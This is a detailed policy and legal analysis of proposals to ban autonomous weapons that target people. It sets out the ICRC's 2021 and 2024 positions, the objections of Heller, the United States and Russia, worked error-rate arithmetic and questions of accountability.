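Heller's main complaint is that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on his conclusions. He draws on decades of psychological research to show that real people are overconfident, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and rely on stereotypes. Danger and uncertainty make these faults worse. Few soldiers in a firefight think about the value of the life they are about to take, since most just want to survive. Those who are out of danger may not reflect either, and Heller quotes a drone pilot who compared the work to a video game. He believes autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have.

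Schwarz and Renic reply that no critic they know of relies on soldiers being good. They argue that the law of war assumes fallible people who can understand what they do and answer for it. They also examine Heller's evidence for the machines' accuracy. One figure, 94.78 percent, comes from a Chinese company's system for sorting photographs of consumer goods. Another, nearly 95 percent, comes from a promotional video for a device that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither is good evidence of how a weapon would perform on a battlefield, though better systems could in time remove this particular objection.

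Heller's argument works against anyone who defends human control by praising the soldier's conscience. It is weaker against the demand that someone be answerable for a killing, because people can be held responsible even for bad decisions.

But one of Schwarz and Renic's examples supports Heller. They describe military staff who approve as many as 80 targets an hour from a software-generated list, in a rapid series of "Accept, Accept, Accept". If people decide like that, requiring a human decision may protect nobody. Asaro anticipated the problem in 2012, when he wrote that a person who approves targets also needs training, information and enough time to think. This condition is reasonable but makes human control slower and more expensive, and armies want autonomy partly for its speed.

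### Target profiles and unequal treatment

In a policy note on the targeting of people, published by Article 36 in November 2019, Maya Brehm counts unequal treatment as a wrong in its own right. IHL forbids adverse distinction, meaning worse treatment because of race, sex, religion or similar grounds. Some features in a target profile, such as a person's outline, movements or clothing, vary with sex, age or ethnicity. A profile can therefore put one group of civilians in more danger than another, whether or not anyone intended it. If the algorithm is opaque, its users may be unable to justify the difference. Brehm considers distinctions based on traits that people cannot easily change especially hard to justify, unlike those based on military insignia.

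The evidence for this is indirect. Article 36 relies mainly on signature strikes, in which critics found that the categories worked against civilian men of "military age", but humans took part in every one of those strikes. The ICRC briefly mentions algorithmic bias and cites research showing that software absorbs human prejudices from the texts it learns from. Neither document reports a test in which a weapon's target profile treated groups differently. The concern is plausible, but this evidence doesn't show how large the effect would be.

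Both sides of the debate cite signature strikes. Heller uses them to show that killing people without knowing who they are is not new, though that does not make it acceptable. Article 36 cites the strikes to explain what is wrong with such killing, and draws on an earlier article by Heller himself for the legal objections.

Soldiers discriminate too. Heller lists social biases among their failings and quotes the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, who expects a machine to kill without any racial or religious motive. But a program without such motives can still reproduce prejudice from its data, and the same error would then affect every weapon that uses the profile. Engineers can, however, test and correct a profile more easily than an officer can correct a soldier's prejudices. Bias alone is therefore as much a reason for strict testing as for a ban.

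The note also makes an argument that applies even if the software works. Armies might try to make autonomous weapons safer by clearing civilians out of an area or by giving medical staff a signal that sensors can read. Anyone who stayed behind, and any medic without the signal, might then have to prove that they were not a target. Article 36 objects that this reverses IHL's presumption of protection in cases of doubt.

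Article 36 concluded that states should prohibit the use of autonomous weapons to target people, but that this alone would not be enough. A German army paper published the month before had suggested that banning lethal systems meant primarily for use against people would be enough. Article 36 objected that such a ban would leave out weapons with several purposes and weapons that injure people without being designed to kill them. It also argued that weapons aimed at objects raise many of the same moral problems, although states may be able to justify some of these weapons in limited circumstances.

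### Which objections single out people

Asaro's argument requires a human to decide about every life an attack takes. It would forbid an autonomous attack on a crewed tank, but not the interception of a missile, which carries nobody. It separates attacks by whether they kill, whereas the ICRC's proposal separates weapons by what they target.

The argument from the user's agency applies even more widely. The ICRC's own example is an armoured vehicle that matches a technical signature. Whether the profile describes a truck or a man, the user does not know which target the weapon will strike, or where and when. The ICRC says the concern is "most acute" for weapons that target people, which is a difference of degree. Justifying a ban on those weapons alone requires the further premise that killing a person calls for a closer link between decision and result than destroying an object does. Most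 people would probably agree, but this premise helps little when destroying the object also kills the people inside.

The argument from mercy also applies to weapons that target objects. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who in December 1943 escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down. Stigler's target was an aircraft, and an autonomous weapon set to attack enemy aircraft would have killed the crew he spared.

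The dignity argument comes closer to singling out weapons that target people, if the wrong lies in describing a human being to a machine as something to destroy. A weapon that searches for tanks contains no such description. But Heyns does not limit the argument this way, since he thinks autonomous weapons reduce bystanders to objects even more clearly than they do the intended targets. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), supporters of a complete ban have also struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that always conflicts with dignity. A ban on targeting people would not need a property that all autonomous weapons share, but it would still need one that bombs and shells lack.

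Unequal treatment is the objection most specific to people, because vehicles have no sex or ethnicity. It could still apply to vehicles if a profile described a kind that mainly one community drives. The objection Heller finds most persuasive applies to any type of target. If machines replace soldiers, democracies will lose fewer of their own people in war and may go to war more easily. He adds that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect.

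Heyns would not ban every autonomous weapon that targets people. He imagines an enemy commander in a building that also contains civilians, where the law might sometimes allow an attacker to flatten the whole building. A machine that could enter, identify the commander and attack only him might be acceptable, because a human chose the target and the machine would act soon afterwards in a confined space. Heyns would still give up such a machine if the risk of misuse elsewhere was too high, as it was with anti-personnel mines. He argues that dignity and the right to life require meaningful human control, so a complete ban on targeting people follows only if one also judges that armies would not keep to the acceptable cases.

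## May 2021: the Red Cross position and what the ban would cover

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its position was stricter than that of Heyns, who thought a few autonomous attacks on people might be acceptable.

The position that the ICRC (2021) published that day makes three recommendations:

1. States should ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, which are those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
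2. States should ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons".
3. States should regulate all other autonomous weapons. They should limit the types of target, for example to military objectives by nature, and the duration, area and scale of use. They should limit the situations of use, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects. They should also require human supervision, so that an operator can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

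The two bans overlap, but each covers weapons that the other would miss. A gun that fires at any warm, moving body is predictable, so only the ban on targeting people would stop it. The ban on unpredictable weapons applies whatever the target, and mostly spells out the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons. Its reach depends on how it treats machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023), a statement issued after that year's Geneva talks, it would cover weapons that learn new targets during use, and perhaps all autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning. A ban on all of these would rule out many weapons that recognise their targets in camera images, including those that look only for vehicles.

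### Why the ICRC moved to specific bans

The ICRC first voiced public concern about autonomous weapons in 2011. From 2015 it urged states to agree on limits, but left open whether these should be set by treaty, policy standards or shared military practice. At the expert group's March 2019 meeting, the ICRC (2019) discussed the options without choosing one. It came closest to its later view in saying that public conscience might demand limits or bans on some types of weapon, such as anti-personnel systems.

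In the same statement, the ICRC explained why it would not be enough to ban "fully autonomous weapons", those beyond any human control. Many governments already considered such weapons unlawful and said they had no intention of building them. The ICRC agreed that they were unlawful, but it wanted a standard that would also apply to the weapons armies were developing. It asked whether states should insist on direct or remote human control over every weapon, with a few exceptions, or accept some autonomy under meaningful human control and ban specific kinds of autonomous weapon. In 2021 it favoured banning specific kinds.

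By then the ICRC was convinced the limits had to be legally binding. It believed existing law left some legal and ethical questions unanswered, and it feared that without new rules, military practice would erode the protection people already had. Armies were investing in weapons that relied more on machine learning and could cover wider areas for longer. The ICRC thought future weapons might target people or operate in towns.

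In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people except mines, so a ban at that point would still have required armies to give up very little. But many remote-controlled weapons could already find and track targets by themselves, and a software upgrade "or even just a change of doctrine" would be enough to let them fire by themselves too.

The ICRC also answered the argument, familiar from Arkin, that machines would obey the law better than soldiers do. It said that people use the weapon in either case, so the right comparison is between people who attack targets they have picked and people who attack targets they have not specifically picked. This is a fairer way to put the question, but it doesn't settle which group would kill fewer civilians. The ICRC also claimed that autonomous weapons "actually weaken precision and accuracy", since their users know less about the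 eventual target. That stretches the word "accuracy", because a munition may hit the middle of a tank every time even if its user doesn't know which tank it will hit.

### The ban word by word

The ban applies only to autonomous weapons, so it does not affect any weapon whose user chooses the specific target.

The word "designed" makes the ban apply before anyone uses the weapon. A company that built a gun to shoot at human figures would be making a banned weapon even if the gun never left the warehouse. Unlike "specifically designed" in the laser protocol, "designed" alone should cover a weapon for which targeting people is only one of several functions, without an added phrase to say so.

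The word "used" extends the ban to the use against people of weapons designed for other targets, such as a munition built to strike trucks. If the ban covered only use, states could still develop and stockpile weapons designed to target people, as long as they didn't use them. The mine treaty's definition depends on design alone, so in this respect the ICRC's proposed ban is broader than the treaty it takes as a precedent.

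"Apply force" includes force that does not kill. A gun that automatically fired rubber bullets at people would come under the ban, although the Geneva talks are officially about "lethal" weapons. "Persons" includes soldiers. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, so the main thing an army would give up is a way of attacking enemy fighters.

The 2021 wording could be read strictly to ban weapons against tanks, because a munition that destroys a tank also applies force to the people inside. The word "directly" in the ICRC's other statements removes most of this doubt. In 2019 the ICRC described anti-personnel systems as those "designed to target humans directly", and in 2023 it called for a ban on weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The 2023 statement also gave tanks as an example of what autonomous weapons might still attack. The "target" therefore means whatever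 the weapon's sensors look for rather than everyone the weapon kills.

The background paper of 2021 fits this reading less well. In it, the ICRC contrasted weapons that target people directly with weapons that target "unmanned military objects such as missiles", and a tank with a crew is neither a person nor an unmanned object. A footnote quoted the ICRC's 2020 joint report with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) as saying that ethical concerns "could also be raised in relation to inhabited military targets", including aircraft and vehicles. The ICRC had evidently not settled the matter, and it invited governments to discuss exactly what the ban should cover.

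The ICRC's *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), a statement to the expert group, still uses the older wording, which refers to weapons designed or used to "apply force against persons". The ICRC seems to treat the two versions as the same ban.

### The draft rules of March 2024

In March 2024 the ICRC sent a proposal much closer to a treaty text to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting views at the General Assembly's request. The *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposes banning any autonomous weapon whose design or use means it is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person.

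The phrase about presence, proximity and contact echoes the mine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It focuses on who or what triggers the force, rather than on who is harmed. This deals with the tank more clearly than "directly" does, because the munition reacts to the tank and not to its crew. The addition about target profiles extends the ban to weapons that never sense a human body. For instance, a drone that homed in on a mobile phone would be reacting to an object, but an army would set it to do so because the phone represents its owner.

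The 2024 submission differs from the 2021 position on several other points:

| | Position of May 2021 | Submission of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Activities under the ban | No list, only the words "designed or used" | Development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer and use |
| Test for targeting people | The weapon applies force against persons | A person triggers the weapon, or the target profile represents a person |
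| Who has to obey | States, to which the ICRC addressed its recommendations | States that join, and armed groups in civil wars on their territory |
| Targets of other autonomous weapons | Military objectives by nature, as an example of a possible limit | Military objectives by nature only |
| Civilians in the area | No civilians or civilian objects present, as an example of a possible limit | Limits on place, time and situation, including to avoid concentrations of civilians |
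| Human supervision | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | The same as far as feasible; a weapon that nobody can switch off in time must be able to destroy or neutralise itself |

The ban on targeting people became broader and more exact. For other autonomous weapons, the restriction to military objectives by nature changed from an example to a rule, but the ICRC now asked armies only to avoid concentrations of civilians, rather than to stay away from civilians altogether. Its later position paper returned to the stricter version, under which armies could use these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

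The ICRC did not want arguments about inspections to delay the bans. It noted that the CCW protocols and the Biological Weapons Convention contain no verification system either. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging example, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The ICRC presented the trigger wording to the Geneva expert group again in August 2026.

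### Six cases

Both the 2021 and the 2024 wording of the ban cover a border sentry gun that opens fire on its own when its sensors detect a human figure. In 2021 the ICRC was aware of guns at some borders and military bases that selected human targets automatically. As far as it knew, an operator still had to authorise each use of force by remote control, which keeps those guns outside the ban. Commercial developers had already offered versions that could fire without an operator's authorisation. The 2024 text forbids anti-personnel autonomous weapons "in all circumstances", so a government presumably could not defend such a gun by arguing that the border was at peace.

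The ban would not stop a missile-defence system from firing at a crewed military aircraft. The system's target profile describes a fast object in the air, and the ICRC lists fighter jets among military objectives by nature. The pilot's presence does not make the system an anti-personnel weapon. Existing law already forbids attacking an airliner, which is a civilian object. The limits on permitted weapons, rather than the ban, would protect its passengers from a mistake. These limits include an exclusion zone in the air and an operator who can stop the system in time.

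For the same reason, the ICRC would allow a loitering munition to search for tanks with crews inside, but only in a confined area, for a limited time and away from civilians. The munition would also need a way to destroy or neutralise itself if nobody could call it off. The ban would apply if a commander set the munition to attack the crew as they climbed out, because the commander would then be using it against people.

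A drone that finds people but attacks only after a person approves each strike is outside the ban, because a person makes the decision. If the drone attacks unless the operator objects within a few seconds, the ban applies, because the operator is only supervising an autonomous weapon. The ICRC added in 2024 that a human action does not count as intervention if it makes no material difference to how the weapon selects or engages its targets. Pressing a button that does nothing would therefore not count, but pressing a working button every time the software asks probably would.

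This is also the case in which armies would lose most from the ban. Approval depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. The ICRC lists several military advantages of autonomous weapons, including that they can continue an attack after the link fails and that a few people can field many of them. An army that accepted the ban would lose both advantages when attacking soldiers on foot, though it could keep them to some extent against tanks.

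A drone that follows a person an operator has chosen is also outside the ban, since the ICRC does not count locking on to a chosen target as autonomy. It is unclear whether the ban applies if the drone loses sight of that person behind a building and then attacks whoever best fits the description, or if the operator supplies a photograph and sends the drone to search. The operator has chosen an individual, but the software determines who that is and when and where to strike.

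Some evidence suggests the ICRC would want to ban a drone that searches for one person's face. In 2021 it listed small armed quadcopters with facial recognition among the systems that could become autonomous weapons. The target profile in the 2024 text represents "one or more persons", so a profile of a single face may be enough. The ban might then also cover Heyns's example of a machine that enters a building to find and attack one enemy commander.

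The most difficult case is a drone whose software can switch between targeting vehicles and targeting people. Its use is fairly easy to judge, though, because the ban applies whenever the drone uses a target profile of a person to attack.

It is harder to judge whether the ban would cover owning such a drone. If the manufacturer has installed a profile for people, the drone is designed to target them, and under the 2024 text an army could not even keep it in storage, whatever it planned to do with it. If the drone instead accepts any profile loaded later, it is doubtful whether anyone designed it to target people, and the ban might take effect only when a soldier loaded a profile for people. Under the submission, states could exempt weapons that can also work without autonomy from the limits while they are not in autonomous mode. But that exemption applies only to the limits, not the ban,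 and it does not address weapons that switch from one kind of target to another. Unless negotiators settled the point, an army could comply with the ban while keeping drones that a software update could turn into banned weapons.

### Soldiers die in tanks too

The distinction between people and objects looks arbitrary when the object has a crew. If it is wrong for a machine to determine who dies, it should make no difference to a soldier whether the machine recognised his outline or his tank's. Either way he dies, and the user of the weapon knew nothing about him.

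The ICRC's own ethical argument is open to this objection. In 2021 the ICRC wrote that most people agree an algorithm should not decide who lives or dies, but acknowledged that they do not always make clear whether this should rule out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. The ICRC itself said only that the concerns are strongest for weapons that target people, which does not by itself explain why those weapons should be illegal and others legal.

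Some experts would set different limits on what autonomous weapons may target. SIPRI (2024) asked a group of them about a munition that would search for enemy tanks for two hours, with no radio link and no civilians in the area. Most tolerated it, mainly because a tank could be presumed to remain a lawful target throughout the attack. A few argued that crewed tanks might have to be off limits, because it is dehumanising for a machine to harm people, even indirectly. Others, concerned about mistakes, wanted to restrict such weapons to large, stationary and militarily important targets.

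The ICRC's main argument for its line is also about the risk of mistakes. A tank is a military objective whenever the munition detects it, whereas a person can gain or lose protection within seconds. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. In one of the ICRC's examples, a weapon that targets a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but a weapon that targets utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Stop Killer Robots (2025) supports the ICRC's line and adds that there is no "stable and universal" target profile of a combatant.

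Al-Monitor (2026) quotes an ICRC representative as saying that the two kinds of weapon the ICRC wants to ban "present the biggest risks" of violations. So the ban is meant to separate weapons by how likely they are to kill unlawfully. This makes much more sense than reading it as a line between attacks that kill people and attacks that do not.

But this defence does more for civilians than for the crew. A munition that recognises only the vehicle cannot detect that the people inside are wounded or trying to surrender. Limits on time and area make a strike on them less likely but do not prevent it. The crew may be able to escape by getting out and away from the tank, since they do not match the target profile themselves. A soldier on foot has no equivalent escape from a weapon whose target profile is a person.

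The ICRC also appeals to precedent. International law already bans exploding bullets, bullets that expand in the human body, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines, and weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays.

These precedents show that governments can work with a line between people and objects, but most of them do not justify this one. Several exist because the weapon causes an especially cruel wound, and an autonomous munition wounds in the same way as a guided one. A closer parallel is the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts certain weapons that scatter fewer than ten smaller munitions, provided that each of these is designed to "detect and engage a single target object" and can disable itself. Legal commentators understand "object" to mean vehicles and equipment. The treaty therefore already treats sensors that detect vehicles more leniently than sensors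 that detect people.

There is also a practical reason to limit the ban to weapons that target people. Armies already use autonomous weapons against aircraft and warships, and in some cases against tanks. Governments would be far less likely to accept a ban on autonomous attacks against anything with a crew, because they would lose these weapons. The ICRC instead asks them to give up using autonomous weapons to target people, which, to its knowledge in 2021, they were not yet doing.

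The ICRC prefers a complete ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons to a rule that depends on the circumstances, based on experience with mines. It says that even if armies could in theory use anti-personnel weapons lawfully, in reality they overwhelmingly do not. That inference is reasonable to the extent that drones resemble mines.

The ban on targeting people is hardest to defend where only soldiers could be hit. SIPRI's experts also considered a munition that would search for up to 20 minutes for enemy soldiers in trenches, where remote control was not possible. Half would have allowed the attack under very strict controls, and half opposed it because they thought the danger to wounded or surrendering soldiers was too high. All of them rejected a munition that would rely on weapons and body language to identify civilians who were about to use force. The ICRC's ban would forbid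 both munitions.

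## 2021 to 2025: the legal dispute over machines that select people

The ICRC's legal case for the ban starts from the delay between activating an autonomous weapon and its firing. In the position paper it first published in October 2025, the ICRC argues that these weapons may attack only targets whose legal status will probably stay the same during that delay, a condition that a tank usually meets but a person often does not. The United States and Russia reply that existing law forbids unlawful attacks with any weapon, and that testing and sensible limits can keep autonomous weapons within the law.

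Both sides start from the same rules of IHL but disagree about whether a commander can obey them without knowing which person the weapon will strike, and about whether a separate ban would add anything.

### Why people are harder targets than tanks

The ICRC treats an attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, because the law requires people to assess whether the attack is lawful, and nobody does so after activation. It points out that the CCW's amended mines protocol already applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

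Because a tank's status is stable, it is feasible to judge a strike on it in advance, though the ICRC claims only that the risk of a mistake is lower than with other objects. For people, it cites an "infinite number of constellations of human movement and behaviour", which no general target profile could cover.

The contrast is less sharp for regular soldiers. An enemy soldier remains a lawful target while asleep, eating or retreating, so his status is nearly as stable as a tank's until wounds, surrender or capture put him out of the fight (hors de combat). The ICRC's argument is therefore strongest where civilians mix with fighters, or where the fighters wear no uniform. Against a regular army in open country, it depends almost entirely on soldiers already hors de combat. There may be many of them, because a prolonged attack leaves wounded men in the area the weapon is searching.

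### What a lawful attack on a person requires

Someone who plans to attack a person has to go through roughly these steps, and a target profile can represent some of them much better than others:

1. Establish that a person is there. A profile of heat, shape and movement can represent this directly.
2. Decide whether the person belongs to the enemy's fighting forces. A profile can include a uniform, a rifle or a position at the front. But some civilians carry rifles and many members of armed groups wear no uniform. Army medics, whom the law protects, wear much the same uniform as the soldiers they treat.
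3. If the person is a civilian, decide whether they are directly participating in hostilities at that moment. Sensors can record what someone does, such as digging beside a road. They cannot record whether the person is burying a bomb for the enemy or mending a pipe.
4. Check that the person is not hors de combat. A profile might include raised hands or a body lying still. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded soldier may also wave incoherently in pain, or crawl towards the enemy's line for treatment, which can look like an advance.
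5. Resolve any doubt. Software can hold its fire below a certain level of confidence. That number does not settle whether the signs are strong enough to justify an attack in the circumstances, which is what the law asks.
6. Weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Sensors may be able to count the people near the target. They cannot measure the advantage, because it depends on the wider battle. Killing a machine-gunner who guards a bridge is worth much less once the attacking army has crossed somewhere else.
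7. Take precautions, and stop the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Software can abort a strike for reasons that someone has programmed. Whether to warn civilians, or to use a different weapon, is for the planners to decide before activation.

The ICRC concludes that assessments of this kind "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae" that engineers could code into a target profile. This is convincing for intentions and military advantage, which cameras cannot see. It is less certain for surrender, because software might learn to recognise the most common gestures. Soldiers cannot see intentions either, but a soldier who is unsure about someone can wait, shout a challenge or ask headquarters for more information.

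The ICRC also argues that an army may break the rule against denying quarter by using anti-personnel autonomous weapons that cannot recognise a clear surrender or a helpless enemy, especially if it uses them in swarms, because repeated strikes could leave no survivors. It quotes the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu, who wrote that deploying such weapons without "appropriate capabilities" to identify and spare the victims of war would be contrary to the rule. This objection would not apply to a weapon that could reliably recognise surrender and wounds.

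The point about surrender also has a legal reply. Additional Protocol I protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. A gunner ten kilometres away does not break this rule by shelling a soldier whose raised hands he cannot see, and defenders of autonomous weapons can claim the same allowance. The comparison is imperfect because the weapon's camera may be only a few metres from the surrendering soldier. No treaty specifies whether an attacker "should recognise" something that a sensor recorded but nobody looked at.

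### What a 1 percent error rate can mean

A simple calculation for a hypothetical weapon shows how much depends on who is in the area. Suppose 1,000 people are present and 20 of them are lawful targets. Suppose also that a classifier, which is software that sorts what it detects into categories, flags 99 percent of lawful targets and 1 percent of everyone else.

The classifier flags about 20 lawful targets. It also flags 1 percent of the other 980 people, or about 10. So about 30 people match the target profile, and it is illegal to attack a third of them, even though the software correctly classifies 99 percent of the people it examines.

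If *p* is the proportion of lawful targets in the area, the proportion of protected people among those flagged is

0.01 × (1 − *p*) / [0.99 × *p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*)]

With the same classifier, the result changes as follows:

| Lawful targets among 1,000 people | Lawful targets flagged | Protected people flagged | Protected people as a proportion of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 | 9.8 | 33% |
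| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 980 | 970.2 | 0.2 | 0.02% |

The problem nearly disappears where almost everyone is a fighter. When only 20 of the 1,000 people are lawful targets, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one protected person in 4,900 if protected people are to make up only 1 percent of those it flags.

The last row supports the case for allowing autonomous weapons against a trench full of soldiers, but only if the software's error rate stays at 1 percent there. In a trench, most of the protected people would be wounded or surrendering soldiers, who wear the same uniform as the others and give off the same heat. If the classifier wrongly flagged half of them, it would send the weapon after 10 of the 20. Those 10 would be only about 1 percent of everyone flagged, so the weapon would look very accurate overall while giving little protection to the soldiers covered by the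 rule on hors de combat.

The length of the attack also matters, because a munition that circles over an area examines the same people repeatedly. If each look carried an independent 1 percent chance of error, the software would have wrongly flagged about half of the protected people after 69 looks. Real software tends to repeat the same mistakes rather than make new ones, so the true figure would probably be lower. The calculation still gives a reason for the time limits that both the ICRC and its opponents favour.

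A human sniper with the same error rates would kill protected people in the same proportion, and software that searched for 20 military trucks among 980 civilian ones would make mistakes at the same rate. An army can reduce the danger to civilian trucks by keeping such a weapon away from places with civilian traffic, but this doesn't work for wounded soldiers, because they become protected where they fall on the battlefield.

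IHL sets no percentage of mistakes that a commander may accept. However, the ICRC says that activating a weapon against military vehicles where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. Applied to people, the same reasoning would forbid the weapon in the first row of the table, but it would not clearly forbid the one in the last row.

### The case that existing law is enough

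Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing law already separates lawful from unlawful uses of these weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL) prohibits using a weapon in a crowded town if it cannot tell fighters from civilians there. A ban would also forbid aiming the same weapon at a position where only enemy soldiers remain, an attack that IHL permits. In a 2021 working paper, Russia told the other parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that the law applies fully to highly autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted". The Russian Foreign Ministry opposes what it calls "artificial prohibitions" on developing and using them.

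The United States has the most detailed national rules. The Pentagon's current policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), allows autonomous weapons to target people but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, explains that this does not mean a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each decision to fire, and that the directive omits the phrase on purpose.

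Under the directive, the armed forces must test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to deceive it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. The people responsible for it must be able to understand and audit its technology. Government lawyers review it before development and again before the armed forces receive it.

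Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve most new autonomous weapons at both stages. A substantial later change to the algorithm or the intended targets requires new approval. The directive exempts a few kinds of autonomous weapon from this senior review, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, but only if they are used against "materiel targets". An autonomous weapon designed to select people therefore needs the approvals, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives them for an urgent military need. So the Pentagon also treats people as a more difficult kind of target, but responds with closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

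American diplomats argue that no single standard of human control could suit every weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis published by the Lieber Institute, a law institute at the US Military Academy, gives the example of a system that defends troops against drones, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. The diplomats also warn that fixed rules could weaken American forces against enemies who ignore them.

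Russia relies on a similar list of safeguards. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), the list includes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack, as well as testing, trained operators and a way to switch the weapon off. These are close to the limits the ICRC proposes for the weapons it would not ban. But Russia holds that each country should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under human control, and it rejects any international standard for doing so.

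Opponents of the ban cite greater precision as both a humanitarian and a legal argument. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the Russian Federation claimed that automation gives existing systems the selectivity and accuracy to comply with IHL. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Heller predicts that autonomous weapons will obey IHL better than soldiers, which supports the same argument.

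If they are right, a ban could conflict with the rule of precautions, which favours the feasible weapon that harms civilians least. Suppose an army has to clear enemy infantry from the edge of a village, and jamming has cut the radio links to its drones. If an autonomous munition would kill two civilians and an artillery barrage would kill twenty, the rule favours the munition, but a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave the army with the artillery.

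### How the ICRC answers

The ICRC accepts much of the argument from existing law. It says that a rigorous legal review should already stop the development of unacceptable weapons and produce many of the limits the ICRC wants. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which an autonomous attack on a person would not carry a significant risk of violations, but it does not claim that every such attack would be illegal. The ban would therefore go further than existing law, much as the mine ban did. An opponent can fairly dispute the ICRC's forecast about risk, but showing that some attacks would be lawful does not refute the ICRC's position.

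The ICRC mainly replies that governments interpret the existing rules differently. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists some of the standards now in use. Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Two governments could review the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. The ICRC wants a treaty so that governments have a common answer in advance.

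Reviews have other weaknesses. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons, but the United States has not joined it, and nothing obliges a party to publish the result. The ICRC adds that reviewers can assess a weapon only if they can understand and predict how it works. If machine learning later changes how the weapon selects targets, the state has to review it again. A review also covers only a weapon's normal or expected use. If a munition passes because its makers intend it for empty desert, a commander can still send it over a town.

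National policy is also easier to change than a treaty. On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what would offset the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

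The requirement of human judgement was in doubt even before the order. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo on AI in January had "apparently removed" it. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would write the requirement into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Foreign governments can hardly rely on a safeguard this unsettled in Washington. A treaty would be firmer, though states can withdraw from one, as some have from the mine ban.

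The ICRC separates selecting the right target from hitting it. Claims about accuracy often cover only hitting the target, but distinction depends on both. Even the War on the Rocks article written to correct myths about the Pentagon's directive says it is easier to imagine showing that such weapons work against ships and planes than against individual people, and that it is harder still to show that a machine can judge whether someone is a combatant.

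The ICRC also expects these weapons to perform worse in war than in tests, because an enemy will jam, hack and deceive them. The Pentagon's directive requires testing against such measures, which reduces the problem, but testers cannot anticipate everything an enemy will think of.

Russia's conduct is poor evidence for its claim that safeguards lead to lawful attacks. The Lieber Institute describes Russian drones in Ukraine that operators steer through fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot affect. The operators keep full control until the drone hits, and have used that control to hunt civilians. These attacks are also a reason not to trust human control too much, since a ban on autonomous weapons would not have protected victims whom people chose to kill.

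The artillery example is harder for the ICRC to answer. The ICRC argues that an army cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that its autonomous weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene. If the army could have used a weapon that a person can stop, the law may require it to use that one. This is a good answer when a remotely piloted drone is available, but not when the only feasible alternative is an artillery barrage. The ICRC must then rely on its argument from mines, that armies would not limit themselves to the acceptable cases, but there is no comparable record for autonomous weapons to support it.

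### Who is responsible when a strike goes wrong

Neither side thinks a machine can be responsible for an unlawful killing. The ICRC writes that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and that the people who plan, decide on or execute the attack remain accountable for judging whether it is lawful. Russia assigns responsibility to the commander or official who sets and orders the mission. The United States also includes the operators and the people who design or approve the weapon. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC leaves aside the practical problem of holding any of these people to account.

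Under Additional Protocol I, a warring party is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, including with autonomous weapons, and may have to pay compensation if they violate the rules. Convicting an individual of a war crime is harder than holding a state responsible, because the prosecution normally has to prove intent or something close to it.

A commander who sends a weapon that fires at any human figure into a busy town knows that civilians will trigger it, and existing law can deal with him much as it would if he had shelled the town at random. If a commander instead uses a well-tested weapon against a trench, and the software mistakes a surrendering soldier for an attacker, probably nobody has committed a war crime. Nobody meant to kill a surrendering soldier, and the commander may have had no reason to expect it. If an engineer had concealed a fault in the tests, a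 national court might convict the engineer of something, but most of the rules on attacks apply to those who plan and carry them out.

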